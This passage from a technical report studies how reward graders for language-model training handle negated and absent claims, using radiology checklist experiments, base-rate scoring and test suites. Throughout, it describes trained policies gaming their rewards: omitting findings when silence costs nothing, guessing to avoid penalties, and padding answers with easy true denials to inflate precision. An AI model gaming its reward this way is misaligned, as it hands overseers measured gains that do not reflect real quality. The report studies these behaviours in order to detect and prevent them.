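where $G$ is the share of pairs with two correct verdicts and $B$ is the share with two wrong ones. If 30% of pairs have two correct verdicts, 20% have two wrong ones and the rest have one of each, $Y$ is 10%. A verifier that always accepts or always rejects gets one verdict right in every pair and scores 0.

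$Y$ can rise because a verifier rejects more sentences, so the researchers also report the false-alarm rate, which is how often the verifier rejects a sentence that agrees with the X-ray's label.

They trained the policy three times with different random seeds and tested the saved checklists on 273 pairs from patients who had no part in training or development. Three verifiers read them as the policy had written them: the one from training, an independent medical model called MedGemma, and a simple rule that looks up the finding and counts silence as absence. These are averages over the three runs, in percentage points:

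| Verifier | $Y$ before training | Change in $Y$ | Change in false alarms | Upper bound on that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 3.3 | +12.6 | −2.7 | +1.9 |
| MedGemma | 2.2 | +11.8 | +3.4 | +8.8 |
| Verifier from training | 4.0 | +6.6 | +6.8 | +11.2 |

The researchers had set a two-part criterion for the two verifiers not used in training. $Y$ had to rise by at least 5 points, with a confidence interval above zero, and the upper bound on the rise in false alarms had to be no more than 5 points. Both verifiers met the first part, but only the simple rule met the second, so the criterion failed and the researchers classify the result as a trade-off.

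The policy learned something about the images. When the researchers shuffled the development checklists among images tested on the same finding, no shuffle matched the real score for any of the three runs. But the learning was narrow. On the development images, the policy went from marking 7% of labelled effusions as present to marking 67%, while its false positives for effusion rose from 1% to 47%. It almost never marked a pneumothorax or a fracture. In one run, only about 4% of the pneumothorax checklist groups contained any difference in reward for the policy to learn from.

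### When silence is free

Before training, the policy listed an average of 10.4 of the 12 findings. Afterwards, the three runs averaged 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9. The lack of a penalty for omissions didn't push every run towards leaving findings out, but it allowed the first run to do so. That run listed only one finding on 30% of its development checklists.

The omissions mattered when a verifier read the checklists without the added absences. In the development tests, the training verifier's false alarms rose by 21.1 points for the run that listed the fewest findings, 10.5 for the middle run and 4.2 for the most complete. This order would fit a verifier that rejected true denials because the checklist had no entry for them, though three runs are too few to establish a trend.

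In one example, the checklist listed an enlarged outline around the heart and added, "No other abnormalities are visible in this radiograph." The sentence to check was "No pleural effusions." The training verifier and MedGemma both rejected the sentence because the checklist didn't mention effusions, even though the general note could reasonably cover them. When the program added an entry marking the effusion absent, both accepted the sentence.

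### The same checklists, different measured gains

The researchers then gave the verifiers the same saved checklists in the training format. On the development pairs, the gain in $Y$ measured by the training verifier rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points, while the gain measured by MedGemma fell from 7.0 to 3.1, although the policy hadn't changed. MedGemma measured almost twice as much improvement as the training verifier when the checklists were left as written, but less when they were in the training format.

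Neither verifier's shift was large enough alone to rule out chance, but the difference between the two shifts was. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance. The difference was 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5), and 7.7 points on the held-out patients. In a further breakdown, most of the difference came from the added absences, and the fixed order had no clear effect.

Six more verifiers received the same checklists. The next table covers sentences that deny a finding the checklist doesn't mention. It shows how often each verifier accepted the denial when given the checklist as written, and when the missing findings were entered as absent. A denial is "correct" if it agrees with the label from the report.

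| Verifier | Correct denials accepted: as written / absences added | Wrong denials accepted: as written / absences added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% / 80% | 1% / 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40% / 99% | 44% / 96% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45% / 97% | 49% / 90% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% / 99% | 54% / 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (used in training) | 64% / 99% | 66% / 97% |
| MedGemma-4B | 79% / 99% | 72% / 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91% / 100% | 80% / 97% |
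| Phi-4-mini | 97% / 99% | 84% / 97% |

The verifiers range from an almost fully open-world reading of silence to an almost fully closed-world one, and model size doesn't explain where each one falls. Most accept correct and wrong denials at similar rates, because a missing entry is weak evidence of whether the finding is present. Adding absences raises both rates together, so it doesn't make a verifier better at distinguishing true denials from false ones.

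When the prompt said that any unlisted finding is absent, the training verifier depended much less on the written absences, but MedGemma, OLMo-2 and Phi-4-mini showed no detectable response. In an exploratory test, marking missing findings "not assessed" increased the training verifier's false alarms on denials more than leaving the entries out did.

The verifiers' explanations can also hide the fact that evidence is missing. The researchers asked them to quote the checklist entry about the finding or reply that there was none. When a development checklist had no such entry, the training verifier correctly replied that there was none 78% of the time. MedGemma never did, and in 42% of these cases it quoted the sentence it was supposed to be checking.

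### Charging the policy for silence

In a follow-up, the researchers subtracted a quarter of the share of findings left out:

$$R' = \max\left(0,\; R - 0.25 \cdot \frac{\text{findings left out}}{12}\right).$$

Each missing finding now reduced the reward by about 0.02. All three new runs listed all 12 findings on every development checklist, but $Y$ did not detectably improve with any verifier. The training verifier's false alarms rose by 5.5 points less than in the original runs, while the simple rule's rose by 3.5 points more.

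That second change came mainly from one run. Among the 149 X-rays with a correct denial to check, that run marked the denied finding as present on 46%, compared with 28% for the corresponding original run. The penalty is the same whether the new entry is right or wrong, so a policy can avoid it by guessing. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest rewarding correct statements of presence and absence separately, but haven't tested this.

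### How far the checklist result extends

All the labels came from the CheXpert labeler, and no radiologist checked them against the images. Labels from reports can differ from what radiologists see in the image, a discrepancy that *VisualCheXbert* (2021) was designed to reduce. Reports rarely mention all 12 findings, so some findings may have been labeled "absent" only because the report didn't mention them. The held-out patients came from the same dataset as the training patients, which makes the test easier than one on patients from another hospital.

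The gain in $Y$ also holds for only one policy model. The researchers trained a second, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, once with the same method and detected no gain. Before training, it listed 2.2 findings per checklist. After training with a reward that filled in every absence, it listed exactly one finding, which it marked as present, and no longer stated any absences.

Even the successful policy is no better at fact-checking than a simpler method, in which the training verifier's model reads the sentence first, looks at the X-ray itself and reasons step by step. On the held-out pairs, the simpler method scored a $Y$ of 16.1%, with false alarms on 18.6% of correct sentences. The same model using the trained checklists scored 10.6%, with false alarms on 55.9%.

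The researchers planned the 6.2-point comparison and the tests on new training runs before reading the results. They added the held-out comparison of formats and the six extra verifiers later, so those results are less secure. The acceptance rates in the table are also based on only about 100 correct and 79 wrong denials per verifier.

A planned study of everyday photographs found no comparable effect. In each of its 516 pairs, one photograph contained an object, such as a boat, that the other lacked. Two untrained models listed the objects they detected, and two verifiers read the lists with missing objects either left blank or entered as absent. The difference in the verifiers' responses between the two formats was −0.7 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 0.7. But the models described the relevant object correctly in about 95% of the photographs, so leaving an object off a list was a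 much more reliable sign of its absence than in the X-ray checklists.

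## Building and testing a grader that handles negatives

Adding explicit absences to the radiology checklists made verifiers accept more denials, both true and false. A grader that handles negatives better needs changes at several steps, from the extractor to the reward formula. Researchers have tested many of these changes separately, but the combination described here is a proposal.

| Step | Status |
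|---|---|
| Store each claim's status, scope and coverage in separate fields | partly tested |
| Check positive, negated and hedged claims by different routes | partly tested |
| Compare the answer with a list of expected facts | tested |
| Subtract the base rate from the credit for a claim | proposal, with precedents in weather forecasting |
| Test the grader on matched pairs | tested |
| Watch for padding and silence during training | partly tested |

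### The claim record

A claim record splits a claim into fields, so that shortening the wording can't remove a "no" or a "known". The extractor fills in the first three fields and the search step the other two:

- **Proposition:** the matter in positive form, such as "there is an effusion".
- **Assertion status:** present, absent, possible, hypothetical or about someone else, as in the clinical labels.
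- **Scope:** the limits of the claim, such as a time, a place or the word "known".
- **Source:** the passage that bears on the claim, or the part of the record searched.
- **Coverage:** whether that source describes everything within the claim's scope.

These are the records for the example note, with the verdicts that follow from them:

| Proposition | Status | Scope | Source | Coverage | Verdict |
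|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has had a fever | absent | his own report | nursing note: no fever at home | not needed | supported |
| The patient has had chest pain | absent | his own report | nursing note: silent | unknown | insufficient |
| There is an effusion | absent | around the lungs, now | X-ray: small left effusion | not needed | refuted |
| The patient has pneumonia | possible | now | X-ray: possibly pneumonia | not needed | supported |
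| The patient has a drug allergy | absent | known allergies, all drugs | no allergy list found | none | insufficient |

Coverage matters only when the source doesn't mention the item in question. If the nursing note were a complete symptom checklist, the coverage in the second row would change to "complete" and the verdict to "supported".

The closest tested version of the last two fields is the certificate that Min and colleagues used on CROWN-QA, which had mixed results. The first error in a certificate was most often a wrong description of the evidence, so a developer should avoid asking the model for that description where possible. The search program can itself record whether it returned a whole allergy section or the five best matches. The record should also include the original sentence, so the verifier can detect a lost qualifier. Nobody appears to have tested either addition.

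### Three routes to a verdict

For a positive claim, the usual search and three verdicts are enough.

For a negated claim, the verifier checks the positive proposition and code reverses the verdict. An "insufficient" verdict stays unchanged unless the source doesn't address the proposition and the coverage field is "complete", in which case the code changes it to "supported". The image-grading experiments support avoiding negated questions, but this still needs to be tested on text. VeriScore uses the claim as its search query, but a grader checking "no trial has tested this drug" should search for trials of the drug, since a single one refutes the claim.

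The verifier's prompt should state how to treat facts that the evidence doesn't mention. Bao and colleagues found that two leading models followed such an instruction perfectly. The three open-weight models they tested changed their answers on more than half of the puzzles when the researchers changed only the order of the rules. A developer using a small verifier should therefore check that its verdicts don't depend on the order of the evidence.

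Under the proposed method for hedged statements, the verifier would check whether the doubt fits the evidence available at the time of writing. "Pneumonia is possible" would be wrong if the X-ray report had already ruled pneumonia out, and too weak if the report had confirmed it.

### Giving silence a price

None of these routes detects omissions, because that requires a list of facts the answer should address, including important negatives. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* shows how such a list can work as a reward. For each training question, the researchers sampled eight answers from the untrained model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and unimportant items and kept the remaining supported claims as a checklist.

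During training, a model labels each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With $C$, $X$ and $M$ for the three counts, two of the reward terms are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+X+M}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+X}.$$

Take the four expected facts for the example record: no reported fever, the effusion, the possible pneumonia and the warfarin. All three summaries below get the first and third right and omit the warfarin:

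| What the summary says about the effusion | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| There is no effusion | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Nothing | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| There is an effusion | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

Together, the two terms score a correct report above silence and silence above a false denial. Recall alone gives silence and a false denial the same score.

A third term averages the scores that a small reward model gives to the truth of the answer's claims. The researchers tried different mixtures on Qwen2.5-14B. Recall here is the count-based kind with $K = 32$, and the win rate is against the untrained model on a separate benchmark:

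| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| FActScore | 0.532 | 0.473 | 54.7% |
| Checklist terms only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness term only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| All three terms | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone nearly halved recall, while using the checklist terms alone slightly lowered precision. Combining them improved both recall and precision. The truthfulness term is still an average over claims, so a policy could raise it by adding easy true claims. The full reward includes a length penalty that limits this.

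The method for building the checklist would probably produce very few absence claims, because each item has to appear in the untrained model's answers and then be supported by Wikipedia, where statements about what didn't happen are rare. For patient summaries, a better starting point is the source, as in the per-fact checks that Fox and colleagues ran on medical notes. A developer can then add the negatives that a decision depends on, such as allergy status before a penicillin prescription.

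### Making unnecessary claims count against an answer

Grading against a list of expected facts discourages silence but does not by itself discourage padding. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward called FORK, which combines rubric coverage with a stricter kind of precision that counts a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary.

To judge necessity, a model matches sentences to the rubric's criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets for that answer. Denials that match no criterion get no credit. If ten denials all match the single criterion "mentions relevant negative findings", each gets a tenth of a unit.

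Suppose six of an answer's eight sentences are correct and necessary, the other two are wrong, and the answer earns 60% of the rubric's weight. FORK's precision is 0.75 and its $F_1$ is 0.67. Adding ten true but unnecessary denials lowers these to 0.33 and 0.43, but raises ordinary precision from 0.75 to 0.89.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 judged the results:

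| Reward | Rubric recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric coverage, absence-based criteria weighted more | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested giving more weight to criteria about what an answer should avoid, but this barely helped (third row). A rubric can list only a limited number of faults in advance, while FORK penalises any sentence that the rubric gives no reason to include.

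That strictness is a risk for useful negatives. If the rubric doesn't ask about allergies, FORK treats "He has no known drug allergies" as padding, so the list of expected facts has to be good. The necessity judgements are also noisy. On 40 answers, the training grader's necessity judgements had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. The correctness check doesn't search for evidence, so it can't replace the methods described above.

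### Subtracting the base rate

A rule for easy negatives that doesn't depend on a complete rubric has to look at how likely each claim was to begin with. Making errors expensive isn't enough. Suppose a right claim earns 1 and a wrong one costs 4. A denial that is true of 95% of patients then earns, on average and without a look at the record,

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 4 = 0.75.$$

The penalty for an error would have to be 19 to bring this down to zero. With that penalty, the policy would also lower its expected score by making any claim it was less than 95% sure of, including many that a doctor would want to hear.

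The alternative is to subtract the claim's base rate $b$, the share of comparable cases in which it is true. With $y = 1$ for a right claim and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the credit is $y - b$. For the denial above, this is $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$ when right and $-0.95$ when wrong, so the blind average is

$$0.95 \times 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.$$

A claim with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - b$ on average, so the policy gains only to the extent that its claims are right more often than the base rate.

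Weather forecasters have long used this idea. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) calls a score equitable if every constant forecast has the same expected score, and traces the property to a measure from 1884. Under the rule above, always answering "absent" and always answering "present" both average zero. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) applies a similar principle to crowd workers, who earn more for matching another worker on an answer that was unlikely beforehand.

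The rule also removes the gain from asserting every possibility. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an answer that says a coin landed both heads and tails. Its ordinary precision is 50%. Subtracting the base rate gives the correct claim a score of 0.5 and the incorrect claim a score of -0.5, for a total of zero.

The grader should add up the credits rather than average them, because with averaging, any true claim with below-average credit would lower the score, however useful it was. Adding them up rewards repetition, so the grader must first remove claims that restate or imply one another, as Jiang and colleagues' CORE filter does.

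### Where the base-rate rule goes wrong

Used alone, the rule rewards alarming claims made on weak evidence. Suppose 5% of comparable patients have an effusion and a faint shadow raises this patient's chance to 10%. On average, "There is an effusion" scores 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05 and "There is no effusion" scores 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, so the policy scores higher by reporting an effusion that probably isn't there.

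*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) objects to equitable scores for weather warnings because the best strategy under them is to warn whenever the chance of the event exceeds its base rate. Taggart and Loveday show that an equitable rainfall score favours wetter forecasts in dry climates and drier forecasts in wet climates, even when the forecaster's beliefs are the same in both.

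An extra cost $\lambda$ for every wrong claim reduces the problem. The average credit becomes $p - b - \lambda(1-p)$, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{b+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the policy needs to be 52.5% sure to assert the effusion and 97.5% sure to deny it. In between, it does better to say nothing or to hedge. Here are the average credits for four claims, with invented probabilities:

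| Claim | $b$ | $p$ | Error costs 4 | Base rate subtracted | With extra cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effusion, said without looking | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| No effusion, breathless patient, clear X-ray | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Effusion, weak suspicion | 0.05 | 0.10 | −3.50 | 0.05 | −0.85 |
| No known drug allergies, from a complete list | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

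If the policy states a confidence $q$, the grader can use the Brier score instead and subtract the penalty from the one that the base rate would have received:

$$(b-y)^2 - (q-y)^2.$$

On average this equals $(p-b)^2 - (q-p)^2$. It is highest when the policy reports its true confidence, and zero when the policy has no information beyond the base rate and reports the base rate. For the patient with the faint shadow, the best-scoring answer is then "10% likely", which a reader could see as "an effusion is possible".

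Both versions need base rates, and errors in those rates add up. If the true rate is 0.95 and the developer's estimate is 0.90, ten blind denials earn a total of 0.5. Counting how often texts mention something would give poor estimates, because people seldom write down the obvious. Jiang and colleagues cite this bias as a reason to estimate probabilities with a trained model. In medicine, a developer could estimate base rates by counting patients in a register.

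The choice of comparison group also affects how much credit a claim gets. "No effusion" might be true of 95% of all patients but only 60% of breathless patients. Using the 95% figure for a breathless patient would give almost no credit for a careful reading of the X-ray. Developers should set the rates before training and keep them fixed, since rates calculated from the current batch would change the best answer from one batch to the next.

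The zero average also depends on correct verdicts. If the verifier accepts every denial, each denial with a base rate of 0.95 scores 0.05, and a policy can raise its total score by writing many of them. A strict open-world verifier refutes some false denials but rarely supports true ones, so even careful denials lose credit.

Finally, a routine negative can still be necessary. The allergy statement in the table earns only 0.10, although a doctor about to prescribe penicillin needs it. Similarly, *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) shows that a long answer can hide an error in its key information, because a plain count weights all errors equally. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which presents a medical model, describes a form of padding called "redundancy-induced dilution", in which the model lowers its measured hallucination rate by adding correct statements of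 little value. The model's reward groups similar claims and penalises errors in core diagnostic statements more heavily. Grouping would catch paraphrases but probably not denials of ten different diseases.

One solution is to score the two kinds of claim separately. Facts on the expected list get credit according to their importance, with no base rate subtracted, and all other claims fall under the base-rate rule. A model can then gain credit on the listed negatives by guessing, because "no known drug allergies" is right for most patients. The developer can counter this by choosing training cases in which about half the patients have an allergy, and by making the penalty for a contradicted item at least as large as the credit for a correct one. The trained model might then predict allergies too often, so the developer should test it on patients in natural proportions.

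### A test suite of matched pairs

A developer should test the grader before using it as a reward. Each pair below changes one thing:

| What changes | First case | Second case | A correct grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The negation | "There is an effusion" | "There is no effusion" | accepts exactly one when the X-ray report settles the matter |
| The coverage | a complete allergy list without penicillin | selected entries from that list | labels "no known penicillin allergy" supported, then insufficient |
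| One omitted fact | a summary with "no known drug allergies" | the same summary without it | scores the first higher if the fact matters |
| The order | the evidence as found | the same evidence shuffled | gives the same verdict |

Published benchmarks include several useful precautions. When building their coverage pairs, Min and colleagues removed items that a model could solve by spotting an obvious mismatch, such as two different years. Bao and colleagues matched each puzzle on which the readings of "not" disagree with a puzzle of similar size on which they agree. The same control works for testing how a verifier treats records that don't mention a symptom. A record that says "no chest pain" supports the denial whether or not silence counts as evidence of absence, so a verifier that fails there has a more basic problem than its treatment of missing evidence.

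Fox and colleagues ran each judge three times and got the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time, which is a reason to repeat the tests. They also held whole consultations out of the tuning set. Notes from one consultation share a transcript, so splitting them between tuning and testing would make the results look better than they are.

The results should be separate for each kind of claim. Here is an invented grader that is right 92% of the time:

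| Kind of claim | Claims | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 850 | 830 | 98% |
| Absence | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Other negated | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| Hedged | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

On the 100 negated claims, including the absence claims, it is right only 55% of the time. A confusion table shows what kind of mistakes it makes on them:

| Correct verdict | Grader: supported | Grader: refuted | Grader: insufficient |
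|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (50) | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Refuted (20) | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| Insufficient (30) | 8 | 1 | 21 |

This grader accepts only 20 of the 50 negated claims it should accept, so using it as a two-label reward would teach a policy to omit true negatives. Another grader could also score 55% by accepting too many claims, and training with it would encourage padding.

Forty absence claims are too few to measure a grader's accuracy on them reliably. With 16 of the 40 judged correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55%. Narrowing that to about five percentage points either side requires around 370 absence claims. A random sample would need more than 9,000 claims to contain that many, so the developer has to collect them deliberately.

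### Monitoring during training

Passing these tests doesn't settle how the grader will behave once a policy adapts to it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and an independent judgement of quality. It reports that hacking sets in late, and that checks during training catch damage that end-of-run scores miss. A developer should therefore save answers at regular intervals and track a few simple figures:

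- average length
- the share of claims that are negated, with absence claims counted separately
- the share of negated claims that are true of nearly everyone
- the share of expected negatives that the answers leave out

A rise in easy or omitted negatives is only a warning sign, because it may come from differences in the training questions between batches. Using the same questions at every check rules this out.

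The developer should also rescore the saved answers with a second verifier, under both readings of silence. Suppose a policy learned to add ten denials to the example note, all on matters that the record doesn't mention:

| Answer | Precision, open-world | Precision, closed-world |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| With ten added denials | 2/15 = 0.13 | 14/15 = 0.93 |

If a gain appears under only one reading of silence, the policy may have adapted to how the grader treats silence. In the radiograph experiment, changing only how the checklists presented missing findings changed the measured gain.

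The second verifier should come from a different model family, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models and still couldn't rule out mistakes that the panel shared with the training verifier. Other settings need to stay fixed, because Amatya and colleagues found that changing the judge, the evidence source or the value of $K$ moved factuality scores more than any of the five training methods they compared. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers, so rescoring with such a filter is also worthwhile.

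Training on a random part of the rubric may make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* removes some criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a question, so that a fixed template works less well. If the allergy criterion is dropped, an answer that omits allergies loses no credit at that step, though the policy still loses credit for the omission at steps that keep the criterion.

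Deliberately building an error into a grader would show more directly whether its treatment of negatives changes what a policy writes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying how known biases built into a verifier lead to hacking. A developer could use this approach to compare two training runs that differ only in how the verifier treats negatives. One verifier would treat anything its sources don't mention as unknown, and the other would accept every denial of it.

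### Cost

Much of the work doesn't have to be repeated for every answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports that building the checklists and training the reward models took about 20 hours, and that both could be reused in later runs. Scoring an answer then took 2.0 seconds with parallel processing and no web searches, compared with 10.6 seconds and 52 searches for FActScore and 10.9 seconds and 33 searches for VeriScore.

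Checks for omissions are more expensive. Ryu and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical prompts, with 16 answers to each prompt and three passes through the data, or about 600,000 answers. Fox and colleagues' single prompt cost $0.046 per note, so scoring that many answers at the same rate would cost about $28,000. Their pipeline would cost about three times as much, provided that all the answers to one training prompt share a list of facts.

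The claim record can keep the rest of the cost down by letting the grader run its most expensive checks only on the claims that need them. If 4% of claims are absence claims and each costs ten times as much to check as an ordinary claim, the total cost of verification rises by 36%.

### Whether stronger models will make this unnecessary

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether a developer can reasonably wait for better models. Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes on Bao and colleagues' logic puzzles when the prompt stated how to interpret "not", but it often repeated the excluded answer on Yoon and colleagues' questions. Neither result shows how well the model would check a negated claim against evidence.

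Better models will probably make some of this design unnecessary. A leading model is unlikely to turn "denies fever and chest pain" into "has chest pain", and it may not need questions phrased positively. Testing a particular model on the matched pairs can show which precautions it still needs.

Other problems would remain even with a perfect verifier. If nothing in a record indicates whether its allergy list is complete, the verifier can't tell, and someone has to supply that information. True but useless denials would still raise plain precision, and a rubric that mostly rewards adding things would still need correcting.
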